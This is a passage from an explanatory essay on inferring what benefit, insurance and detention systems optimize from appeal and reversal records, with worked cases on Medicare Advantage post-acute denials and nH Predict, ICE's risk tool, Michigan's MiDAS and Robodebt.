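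These results depend on the assumption that everything the researchers can't observe follows a bell curve. The model uses this assumption to avoid the infra-marginality problem, and a statistical test of the model's fit gave a borderline result. When Low and Pistaferri remove the estimated noise from self-reported health, the rates fall to 45% for women and 29% for men and the gap grows to 16 points, so the gap doesn't depend on people reporting their health perfectly. The study's records end before the hearing stage, so judges may have corrected some of these errors later.

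### A check on later employment

Low and Pistaferri also run an outcome test, using later employment in place of reversals. If SSA applies a stricter standard to women, the disabled women it rejects should be more severely ill on average than the disabled men it rejects, and less likely to be working afterwards.

Among people who were wrongly denied, women worked less than men. Adding up the published coefficients gives a difference of roughly 10 percentage points, which is large in a group where only 5% were working. Comparing all refused women with all refused men shows no difference in employment over the next three years, but that comparison combines wrongful denials with correct ones, and the mix may differ between men and women.

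The refused women might have worked less for reasons unrelated to SSA. To check this, Low and Pistaferri ran the same analysis on employment five to ten years before the decision and found no statistically significant difference. The coefficients, added up in the same way, imply that the wrongly refused women had been about 2 points more likely to work than the men, so they don't seem to have been less inclined to work already. But the test compares averages, so the refused women could be sicker for reasons other than a higher bar.

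### Preferences or beliefs

Low and Pistaferri note that their results could also arise if evaluators value both sexes equally but wrongly believe that women are better able to keep working. This belief can produce the same denials as a higher bar for women, so the study can measure only the combined effect of the two.

Such a belief might come from SSA's forms. SSA often asks applicants who reach the stage where the gap appears whether they look after other people and which household chores they can do. Women tend to do more of both, so an evaluator may conclude that they could also manage a job. SSA could test this by removing these questions from a random half of the forms. If the gap shrank, that would be evidence that beliefs contribute to it, because removing the questions gives evaluators no reason to care more about wrongly refusing a woman.

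Which remedy works also depends on the explanation. In a simulation where applications don't state the applicant's gender, evaluators guess it from other details and still hold women and men to different bars. The wrongful denial rate falls from 62% to 57% for women but rises from 50% to 53% for men, and the overall rate hardly changes. Holding women to the same bar as men would reduce the overall rate from 57% to 42%.

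Having evaluators write down the probability that each claim is valid before they decide it separates their preferences from their beliefs more directly. An evaluator who approves men's claims but refuses women's when the estimate for both is 60% is applying a higher threshold to women. One who approves every claim above 50%, but whose estimates for women are too low, has mistaken beliefs about their claims. Evaluators could adjust their estimates to justify a decision they had already made, so SSA should collect the estimates from people who won't decide the claim, or reward accurate estimates.

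In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) shows how to look for mistaken beliefs without asking decision makers what they believe. The method needs a characteristic that helps predict the outcome but doesn't change how much the decision maker cares about each error. Suppose an auditor assumes that a wrongful refusal is equally bad for back-pain and depression claims, and that the same is true of a wrongful approval. The office refuses a group of back-pain claims of which 70% are valid, but approves a group of depression claims of which 50% are valid. An accurate office would need an approval threshold above 70% to refuse the back-pain claims and below 50% to approve the depression claims. No single weighting of the two errors fits both decisions, so the office must be misjudging how likely claims are to be valid in at least one group.

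Rambachan applied the method to judges in New York City who decide whether to release defendants before trial, and estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes about who is risky. A defendant who stays in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody sees what that person would have done if released. Because the court assigns judges more or less at random, the outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges help estimate what defendants jailed by stricter judges would have done.

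The method can't settle whether SSA weighs errors differently by gender as it stands, because gender can't be the neutral characteristic in that dispute. An auditor could still use type of illness as the neutral characteristic to find out whether evaluators misjudge some women's claims. But if SSA weighs errors differently by illness, the auditor will mistake a preference for a misjudgment. An office might, for example, require stronger evidence of depression because it particularly dislikes paying for conditions that are easy to fake.

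### Skill can look like strictness

The earlier comparison between a strict judge and a lenient one assumed that the lenient judge would approve everything the strict one would. That assumption fails if they differ in skill. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 claims, half of them valid, and both treat a wrongful approval as four times as bad as a wrongful denial, so their threshold for approving a claim is an 80% chance that it is valid. The first office sorts its claims into two equal piles, one 90% valid and the other 10% valid. It approves the first pile and refuses the other, which contains 50 valid claims. The second office is less skilled at sorting, so its piles are 70% and 30% valid. Neither pile reaches 80%, so it refuses all 1,000 claims, including the 500 valid ones. The second office looks much harsher, even though it weighs errors the same way.

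Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, found this kind of effect among radiologists diagnosing pneumonia for the US veterans' health service. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If radiologists had differed only in caution, this group should have missed fewer, which suggests that they were worse at reading the X-rays. Chan and colleagues estimate that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones sensibly diagnose more often to be safe. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses.

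This study had two advantages over most audits of claims. Patients were assigned to radiologists almost at random, and later records showed when someone without a diagnosis had pneumonia after all. A benefits agency could get the equivalent by having independent reviewers re-decide a random sample of each examiner's denials and approvals. If two examiners are equally skilled but one requires stronger evidence to approve a claim, that examiner would wrongly deny more claims and wrongly approve fewer. An examiner who makes more of both errors than another is less skilled.

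Even perfect records would not fully show how much weight a system gives each kind of error. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) consider how a machine might learn what people want by watching what they do. They prove that any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. An office that refuses most valid claims might be competently saving money, trying to pay valid claims but getting nearly all of them backwards, or following a routine with no goal at all. Choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out all the odd ones, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that some are about as simple as the sensible one.

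An auditor therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes. A modest assumption is that staff who know for certain that a claim is valid and want to pay valid claims will usually approve it. This rules out the office that gets everything backwards, and the auditor can test the money-saving explanation by giving staff files whose validity is beyond doubt. If staff still refuse those claims when no rule requires them to, they aren't refusing for lack of information.

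### Do officials pursue a single objective?

All of these methods rely on the system having a stable objective. Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, tested this with 929 senior officials in Pakistan who were training for promotion. Each official picked two of nine priorities, such as education and health, and divided a hypothetical budget between them up to ten times. The relative price changed each time, so cutting some money from schools might buy a lot of health care in one round and little in the next.

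Some patterns of choice don't fit any objective. If an official picks plan A when plan B is affordable, and later picks B when A would cost less, no fixed ranking of the plans explains both choices. Naseer and colleagues scored each official from 0 to 1, where 1 means no such contradictions. The median score was 1, and 5% of officials scored below 0.883. Among simulated people who chose at random, a quarter scored below 0.854.

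This is a fairly weak test, because ten choices give a person few chances to contradict themselves. The researchers also checked whether the choices fit a formula with two parameters, one for the relative importance of the two priorities and one for how readily the official would trade between them. The median score was 0.93, compared with 0.82 for simulated people whose choices were consistent but otherwise arbitrary. So most individual officials behaved roughly as if they had a single objective, at least when nothing real was at stake.

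About 81% of them treated their two priorities as complements, trying to keep the two budgets similar even when one priority had become much cheaper. If claims officials think about errors in the same way, the error-cost ratio would change with an office's caseload, because an office that already makes many wrongful denials would put more weight on avoiding the next one. An auditor should therefore estimate the ratio separately for periods with many denials and periods with few.

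The officials also differed widely, and none of the characteristics the study examined predicted how readily an official would trade one priority for the other. This variation makes it harder to assign an objective to a whole office. Suppose an office divides claims at random between two officials, one with a threshold of 0.5 and the other with 0.8. It approves every claim above 0.8, none below 0.5, and half of those in between. If an auditor tried to fit a single threshold, every value from 0.5 to 0.8 would fit equally well. The office would look like one inconsistent person, though both officials are consistent, and its apparent objective would change if one of them left. Records that identify the official behind each decision would solve this problem.

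An institution's results may also differ from what its officials want. Education was the most popular priority in the experiment, chosen by 63% of the officials, but Pakistan spent less than 2% of its GDP on education in 2023. Naseer and colleagues point out that these facts may not conflict, since the officials who chose education gave it slightly less than half of the budget on average. Officials also negotiate spending with politicians, who need to win elections.

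## Worked case: denials of nursing and rehabilitation care in Medicare Advantage

Many Medicare patients leave hospital too ill to go home. A skilled nursing facility gives them short-term nursing or therapy every day. An inpatient rehabilitation facility provides more intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. A long-term care hospital treats people with several serious conditions, for more than 25 days on average. Medicare Advantage insurers usually require advance approval for these stays, and 95% of members are in plans that require it for skilled nursing, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

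The insurer decides whether to pay for the admission, and later when to stop paying. An audit should keep these decisions apart because different people hear the appeals:

- An appeal against a refused admission goes back to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its denial, an independent review entity that works for Medicare automatically hears the case.
- An appeal against the end of a stay goes straight to an outside body under contract to Medicare, called a quality improvement organization.

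### The contractor and its software

Several insurers pay a contractor, naviHealth, to make both kinds of decision. It began reviewing care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. (It now goes by Home & Community Care, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.)

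UnitedHealth Group explains its process in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, review the cases and can approve care but not refuse it. A coordinator who can't tell whether the care is necessary passes the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decides.

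naviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses the records of similar past patients to forecast how long someone will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain and where they will go next. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the forecasts to plan discharges and to help choose the dates on which they check whether a stay is still necessary. It says that physicians don't rely on the forecasts to refuse care, that coordinators stopped using them for admission requests in May 2023, and that naviHealth doesn't use the software for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals at all.

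### What the lawsuits and the Senate investigation allege

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that nH Predict had replaced doctors' judgement. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken a leg and an ankle. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive turned critic of the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that the family then paid for nearly a year of care. He also cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the software predicted. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so the target was presumably an average over many patients.

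The allegations are mostly about ending stays, but at least one plaintiff's case concerns admission to a facility. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it refused skilled nursing care for William Hull on 24 July 2023, a few weeks after his cardiac arrest. UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admission requests two months before the refusal.

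The complaint alleges that about 90% of challenged denials were reversed but only 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only challenged denials, so it doesn't establish the software's error rate, although some people now quote it as one. If patients appealed 0.2% of denials, anywhere from about 0.2% to 99.98% of all denials could have been wrong. The 0.2% may instead be a share of policyholders, which is how a JD Supra summary of a similar suit against Humana describes it.

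The 2024 investigation by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has better evidence of a change. UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the summary in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). But UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the software together, so we can't tell from the increase which of them caused it. The court also found no evidence that naviHealth used the software at rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals, and if it never did, the software can't have directly caused any increase there.

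The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it pays and evaluates the people who review post-acute care. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code. ArentFox Schiff expects the documents to stay confidential, so outsiders may learn little from them.

A verdict wouldn't settle what the system optimizes either. The court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims mainly concern whether UnitedHealth kept a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Knowing who made the decisions wouldn't show whether they were right, because physicians could have applied too strict a standard for approving care and software could have applied the correct one.

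Neither suit is close to trial. In Minnesota, Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and required both sides to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may have moved, because in September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) postponed the plaintiffs' expert reports and asked for a proposal on the other deadlines. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge let the Humana suit go ahead in August 2025. In that suit, the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) set a deadline of 15 October 2026 for the class certification motion and allowed written arguments until April 2027.

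### What the inspector general found

In June 2026, the health department's inspector general published two studies of admission requests. According to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for post-acute and long-term care, the studies cover decisions made in June 2024 by 19 parent companies with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing. HHS OIG's companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers the two more expensive services. The costs and some of the rates in the table come from KFF, and the last four rows are derived from the other rows.

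| | Skilled nursing | Rehabilitation | Long-term hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a stay in traditional Medicare, 2023 | $16,000 | $24,000 | $43,000 |
| Requests denied | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Denials appealed | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Appeals reversed | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Denials per 1,000 requests | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Reversals per 1,000 requests | 21 | 72 | 84 |
| Denials left standing per 1,000 requests | 99 | 468 | 566 |
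| Possible share of denials that were wrong | 17–99% | 13–82% | 13–77% |

naviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

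These figures are weak evidence about nH Predict. They cover only admissions, in a month more than a year after coordinators supposedly stopped using the software for admissions. If UnitedHealth's account is true, something else produced the denials behind the 97% figure.

The high reversal rate is a feature of the whole market, not just of naviHealth. The company issued about 58% of the skilled nursing denials. If patients appealed those as often as the rest, insurers must have reversed roughly 92% of the other appealed denials to produce an overall rate of 95%.

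### Why the two rates rank the services differently

Skilled nursing has by far the lowest denial rate and the highest reversal rate. An auditor who looked only at reversal rates would start with skilled nursing, even though long-term hospital requests produce four times as many successful appeals and nearly six times as many denials that stand.

Reversal rates may fall partly because patients appeal weaker cases when more money is at stake. Appeal rates do rise with the cost of the stay, but this effect is probably too small to explain the whole drop. In the earlier model where patients' chances of winning are spread evenly, appeal rates of 18%, 31% and 36% would produce reversal rates of 91%, 84.5% and 82%. The actual rates fall much further.

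Many of the requests for the two expensive services may also be weak. A patient who needs therapy may not need a rehabilitation facility, and the insurer can deny the request on the ground that a nursing facility would do. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, cites a 2018 inspector general's report estimating that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that wasn't reasonable and necessary. If doctors often ask for more care than the rules allow, insurers will deny many requests and win many appeals.

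The reversal rates are also surprisingly close to the approval rates for first requests:

| | First requests approved | Appeals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 88% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation | 46% | 43% |
| Long-term hospital | 35% | 36% |

An appeal succeeded about as often as a new request for the same service. This could happen if appeals supplied missing documents and insurers then judged the completed files like any others, or if decisions were so inconsistent that an appeal was just another try with the same odds. But the match may be a coincidence, because it doesn't hold for individual insurers. Becker's reports that CVS, which owns Aetna, denied 51% of rehabilitation requests but reversed more than 80% of those denials on appeal. UnitedHealth denied 71% of long-term hospital requests and reversed over half on appeal.

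Reversal rates probably depend a great deal on how each insurer treats appeals. For rehabilitation, one insurer reversed 14% of appealed denials and another reversed 86%. The low rate may reflect a reluctance to reverse denials rather than sound first decisions, and an insurer has more reason to resist paying for a $43,000 stay than for a $16,000 one.

### What a denial costs the insurer

Under the earlier cost rule, denying a request costs *a*(*k* + *rc*) on average, where *a* is the appeal rate, *k* the cost of handling an appeal, *r* the reversal rate and *c* the cost of the care. For skilled nursing this is

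0.18 × (*k* + 0.95 × $16,000) = $2,736 + 0.18*k*.

Denial looks very cheap for nursing care, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals. If each appeal costs $1,000 to handle, denying nursing care costs about $2,900, compared with $16,000 for approving it. A denial costs about $3,200 plus 0.31*k* for rehabilitation and about $5,600 plus 0.36*k* for a long-term hospital, where *k* is the cost of handling an appeal.

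The true savings are smaller. These estimates use what traditional Medicare pays, and a private insurer may pay less. Patients who are denied one kind of care may also need another. If a patient denied rehabilitation goes to a nursing facility instead, the insurer saves about $8,000 rather than $24,000. Denials also delayed admission by five to six days on average, and the extra time in hospital may cost the insurer money, depending on its contract with the hospital.

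As in the market-wide figures, insurers approved too many requests to be concerned only with saving money. The model with a penalty for wrongful denials fits better. Suppose an insurer treats each wrongful denial as a $50,000 loss, whatever the service. Ignoring the cost of handling appeals, it would approve a request if the chance of it being valid was at least 27% for a nursing stay, 42% for rehabilitation and 75% for a long-term hospital. This insurer would deny a larger share of requests for more expensive care, as real insurers do. (In Massachusetts, denials of claims for care already provided followed the opposite pattern.) But real insurers might also show this pattern if Medicare's rules are harder to meet for more intensive care, so denial rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

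The better test is whether insurers apply a stricter standard to people who are less likely to appeal. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of skilled nursing requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Residents with dementia may find it hard to appeal, which would make denying their requests cheaper. But insurers may also believe that residents can get enough care where they already live. The inspector general's summary doesn't give separate appeal or reversal rates for residents. If residents appealed less often and independent reviewers found a larger share of their denials wrong, cost saving would be the more likely explanation.

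### Could the denials be accurate?

The selection effect can make accurate decisions look bad, but it would have to be extreme to do so here. Out of 1,000 nursing denials, patients appealed 180 and won 171. If every other denial was correct, then all 171 patients with valid claims appealed, and only 9 of the 829 with invalid claims did. Appeals by hospital patients and their families are unlikely to match valid claims that closely. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, points out that older people in cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. If only half of the patients with valid claims appealed, 34% of the denials were wrong.

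This argument assumes that a reversal means the denial was wrongful, which AHIP disputes in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026). AHIP says the inspector general gave no reasons for the denials, so nobody can tell medical denials from administrative ones, such as those for a missing document or a facility outside the insurer's network. It also says insurers often reverse a denial because the provider has sent information missing from the first request.

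AHIP is right that the published rates can't rule this out, and missing documents probably explain some of the reversals. They would also explain why appeals succeed so often in skilled nursing, where insurers approve most complete requests. It's less clear that they explain UnitedHealth's 99.7%, because some patients with incomplete requests presumably don't need skilled care, and a few of them should lose their appeals once the documents arrive. Missing documents also don't obviously explain why one insurer denied 0.4% of nursing requests and another 23%, unless the second asked for much more paperwork or dealt with hospitals that were more careless.

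If AHIP is right, the insurers still have a problem. At least 17% of nursing denials ended in approval, after a delay, for want of something that a phone call might have obtained. An insurer that puts weight on wrongful denials would have a reason to make that call first. (The insurers that AHIP represents have promised to streamline their approvals, but that was in June 2025, a year after these decisions.)

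The remaining explanations have less support. A speed target should lead naviHealth to approve more requests, because a coordinator can approve a request alone but must involve a physician to deny it. Mismatched billing rules don't easily explain denials of requests made before treatment, although out-of-network denials are a related problem. A deliberately high bar for approval remains possible. If the insurers at the two ends of the range received the same kinds of requests, they would disagree on at least 22.6% of them, but their requests may differ because patients weren't assigned to insurers at random.

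### Does outside review make insurers give in?

KFF offers another explanation for the 95%. A decision against an insurer by the independent review entity lowers the plan's star ratings, Medicare's published quality scores. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore deny freely and then reverse itself whenever someone appeals.

Outside review can't be the whole explanation, because it also applies to the other two services, where insurers upheld more than half of the denials that patients appealed. The threat of review matters most when the insurer expects to lose. Suppose a loss at outside review costs the insurer $16,000 in lower ratings. Let *c* be the cost of the care and *v* the chance of losing. Upholding a denial is worthwhile if the expected saving, (1 − *v*) × *c*, exceeds the expected penalty, *v* × $16,000. For a $16,000 nursing stay, the insurer should approve the care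 once *v* passes 50%. For a $43,000 long-term hospital stay, it should uphold the denial until *v* reaches 73%.

Higher stakes would therefore make insurers defend more denials of expensive care. But to explain why they conceded 95% of nursing appeals, we would also have to suppose that they expected to lose most of them, or thought that defending the denials wasn't worth the trouble. Expecting to lose is close to admitting that the denials were weak.

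KFF doesn't give the outside reviewer's own reversal rate, which would be more useful for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals than for nursing. Insurers upheld only about 9 of every 1,000 nursing denials on appeal, presumably the ones they found easiest to defend. Even if the outside reviewer agreed with all nine, the other 991 could still be wrong. In rehabilitation, about 177 of every 1,000 denials would reach the outside reviewer, and in long-term hospitals about 230. A high reversal rate for those two services would suggest that insurers were defending bad denials, while a low one would support their claim that many requests fail Medicare's rules.

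### Decisions to end a stay

When an insurer ends coverage of a stay, an outside organisation decides the appeal. Acentra Health, which hears these appeals in 29 states, reviewed nursing cases from May 2024 to April 2025. Lipschutz's *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* summarises the results for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which helps patients appeal.

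Members of private plans filed 93% of the appeals but made up 51.6% of Medicare beneficiaries in those states, so they filed about 12 times as many appeals per person as people in traditional Medicare. Acentra judged that 92% of the patients still needed skilled nursing or therapy when they received the notice ending their coverage.

Many patients won an appeal and soon received another notice. Repeats made up 27% of private plans' notices, and one patient received 12. Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77% of the repeat appeals. This is better evidence of error than the 95% for admissions, because the reviewer had no money at stake and the patient had often had little time to recover. Since January 2025, Medicare has told plans to specify how a patient's condition has changed since the last successful appeal. Plans that keep losing such cases seem to be repeating a decision that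 reviewers have already rejected.

The 77% still doesn't represent all ended stays. It leaves out people who gave up after one notice, because only people who had already appealed could bring a repeat appeal. A patient who fights ten notices also counts ten times as much as one who fights a single notice. Even persistent patients can give up. Lipschutz describes an 82-year-old with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg who received her first notice after seven days. She appealed six times in all, spent an estimated 20 hours a week on the appeals, and left after the last denial.

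Acentra's results cover all private plans in its states, so they don't isolate nH Predict, but they concern the kind of decision the software is most likely to influence. Both sides in the lawsuit could be partly right about that influence. Suppose the software forecasts a 17-day stay for 100 similar patients, and 50 of them need longer. If coordinators schedule a review for day 17, those 50 all face a decision then, and some will lose coverage they would have kept if the review had come later. A physician would have made every denial, as UnitedHealth says, but the forecast would still have affected who lost coverage.

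### Records that would settle it

The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on every request, including the service and the contractor. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented. CMS is running a pilot with more detailed data, but KFF expects it to be several years before the results are available. These records would do the most to separate the explanations:

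| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Reason for each denial and reversal, with the date each document arrived | Did the insurer misjudge the patient or lack the records? |
| Outside reviewer's decision on each upheld denial | Were insurers right to defend their rehabilitation and long-term hospital denials? |
| Appeals and outcomes for nursing home residents | Do insurers set a higher bar where appeals are rare? |
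| Insurer, contractor and physician for each decision | Is naviHealth stricter than others with similar patients? |
| Predicted stay, review date and date coverage ended | Does the forecast affect when patients lose coverage? |

Yaver has proposed that insurers explain every reversal, which would supply the first row. An auditor should also have independent physicians review a random sample of the 82% of nursing denials that nobody appealed. Selection would explain most of the 95% reversal rate if about 5% of the sampled denials were wrong, but much less if half were.

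The last row allows a direct test of the allegation about nH Predict. The auditor would count how many stays ended on each day before and after the predicted discharge date. Accurate forecasts would produce some clustering around that date. A sharp spike on the date itself, especially among patients whose medical notes show no recovery that day, would suggest that the forecast was driving decisions.

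The software was no longer used for admission requests after May 2023, which allows another test. If it had been raising denials, naviHealth's denial rate for nursing admissions should then have fallen relative to those of other contractors and insurers. The comparison would have to stop at the end of 2023, because new Medicare prior authorization rules took effect in 2024 and could have changed everyone's decisions.

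## Checking the method on systems whose rules were later disclosed

An auditor rarely learns whether an inference from appeal records was right, because few organisations publish the rules they follow in practice. Lawsuits, inquiries and leaked documents have revealed at least part of the rule in five systems. For each, we can compare what outsiders could have seen beforehand with what was disclosed later.

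### A risk tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has 48 hours after an arrest to decide whether to detain the person during the deportation case. For many of those arrested, an officer may order release if the person isn't dangerous and is likely to attend hearings. Since 2013, officers have used a risk-assessment tool that originally recommended release, release on bond (a deposit), detention, or referral to a supervisor.

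People in ICE detention can ask an immigration judge for bond. In New York City, they waited weeks or months for that hearing, and judges then granted bond to about 40% of them, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Class Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus and Class Complaint* (2020), which began the case *Velesaca v. Decker*.

A reversal rate of 40% wouldn't have stood out, because it is well below the 65% for PIP tribunals and has innocent explanations. For example, by the time of the hearing, many people had found a lawyer and collected letters of support that the ICE officer never saw. The figure also covers everyone who had a hearing, so it can't show whether ICE was detaining people it considered safe.

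ICE's first decisions were far more informative. NYCLU obtained them through a freedom of information request. David Hausman, who also studied the harsh immigration judges discussed earlier, analysed them for the court. The table uses his counts, which the judge quotes (Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*).

| New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
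|---|---|---|
| Everyone: released | 16% | Under 2% |
| Everyone: given bond | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Rated low risk: released or given bond | 47% | 4% |
| Rated low risk: detained without bond | 53% | 96% |

ICE removed the tool's bond recommendation in about 2015 and its release recommendation on 5 June 2017, which left only detention and referral to a supervisor. ICE also made referrals much rarer, so the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

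*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared ICE's decisions just before and just after that date. The chance of release fell from about 10% to about 5%. The people ICE arrested are unlikely to have become more dangerous overnight, so this is good evidence that the new software caused the drop. Officers had overridden well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain.

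The tool probably doesn't explain all of the much larger fall in New York. Some of that fall came before June 2017, since the office had released about 40% of the people it arrested in 2013 and 2014. The plaintiffs alleged that the office had also adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody.

ICE denied it. A senior official in the New York office told the court that officers considered each case individually, and that 2,108 of the 2,477 people arrested in fiscal year 2019 had a conviction or a pending criminal charge. Hellerstein replied that this couldn't explain an abrupt change, because ICE hadn't claimed that the share with criminal records jumped in 2017. In fact, arrests of people without criminal records had increased. When decisions change suddenly, an auditor can test any rival explanation by checking whether the proposed cause changed at about the same time.

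Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed. But his ruling does not independently confirm the inference, because he relied on the same figures an auditor would have used, and nobody produced a written instruction. The change to the tool is better documented, because Evans and Koulish obtained the algorithm and published its method in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

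What ICE did next makes its account harder to believe. In 2022 it settled the case and agreed to consider each person individually. From then until February 2025, the New York office released 0.8% of people and gave bond to 0.4%, according to Newsday. Hellerstein ruled in August 2025 that ICE was breaking the settlement. (There are faint signs of individual judgement in the older data, because three of the four bonds that the office set after June 2017 went to people the tool rated low risk.)

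### Michigan reviews the cases nobody appealed

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits in Michigan had committed fraud, often without human involvement. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The first decision is an accusation rather than a denial, but the accused can appeal it in the same way.

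Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed, and describes this as a 92% error rate. These early results couldn't establish the error rate for all fraud findings, because the people who appealed might have been mostly innocent. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified the people it accused, so many couldn't appeal in time.

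The agency then did something very unusual and reviewed every case from the period in which it had imposed a penalty and nobody had appealed. MIRS News Service gives the results:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

The share of unappealed decisions that are wrong, *u* in the earlier formula, is usually unknown. Here it was about 0.7, while in Medicare Advantage in 2019 it was only about 0.1. Yet both systems had high reversal rates, and Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials.

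Selection made a smaller difference in Michigan, perhaps because the notices were poor. People who never learned of an accusation couldn't appeal, however strong their cases, so those who did appeal may not have been very different from those who didn't.

The error rates in partial results differed widely from the final rate. The agency's first review found that 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of another 28,000 cases and found 47.5% wrong. The final figure was 70%. The first batch probably contained mostly cases decided by computer alone, and the second mostly cases that an investigator had seen. A random sample of a few hundred cases would have come closer to the final figure than either batch.

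The main cause of the reversals in the May results was that the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, which it had done in 72% of them (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). For example, someone might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job, and claim benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Averaging the $6,500 over 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so the person appears to have hidden $500 in wages during every week of the claim.

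After the US Department of Labor disallowed this practice, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, and many didn't. A few of the people it cleared may have committed fraud that it could no longer prove, so the 70% is better read as the share of accusations without adequate evidence than as the share of innocent people.

An auditor who read 50 of the successful appeals would probably have seen the same bad calculation repeatedly. None of the six explanations in the earlier table describes a bad calculation. The closest match is the mistaken belief discussed at the start, where an office misjudges how likely a claim is to be valid. An auditor who considered only those six explanations might have concluded that Michigan had deliberately set a low bar for accusing people. That may also be partly true, since an agency that worried about false accusations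 would have tested the calculation before using it on tens of thousands of people.

The error rate in the table was about half as high when investigators were involved, but that may be because the computer referred stronger cases to them. Even in those cases, 44% of the findings were overturned.

### Robodebt and the rulings that stayed private

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake over a longer period. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights and issued a debt notice if the result suggested that benefits had been overpaid. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In 2023, a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

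The government had been losing appeals on this point for years. Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which began questioning the legal basis for averaging in 2016. In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The responsible minister later said the Royal Commission had counted at least 424 tribunal cases on the use of averaging (Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*).

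Outsiders saw very little of this, because rulings at the tribunal's first level weren't public. An appeal to the second level would have made the cases public, but the government didn't appeal Carney's decisions or similar ones that followed. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the Commission's finding that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging. The Commission also found that this shielded the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, from bad publicity.

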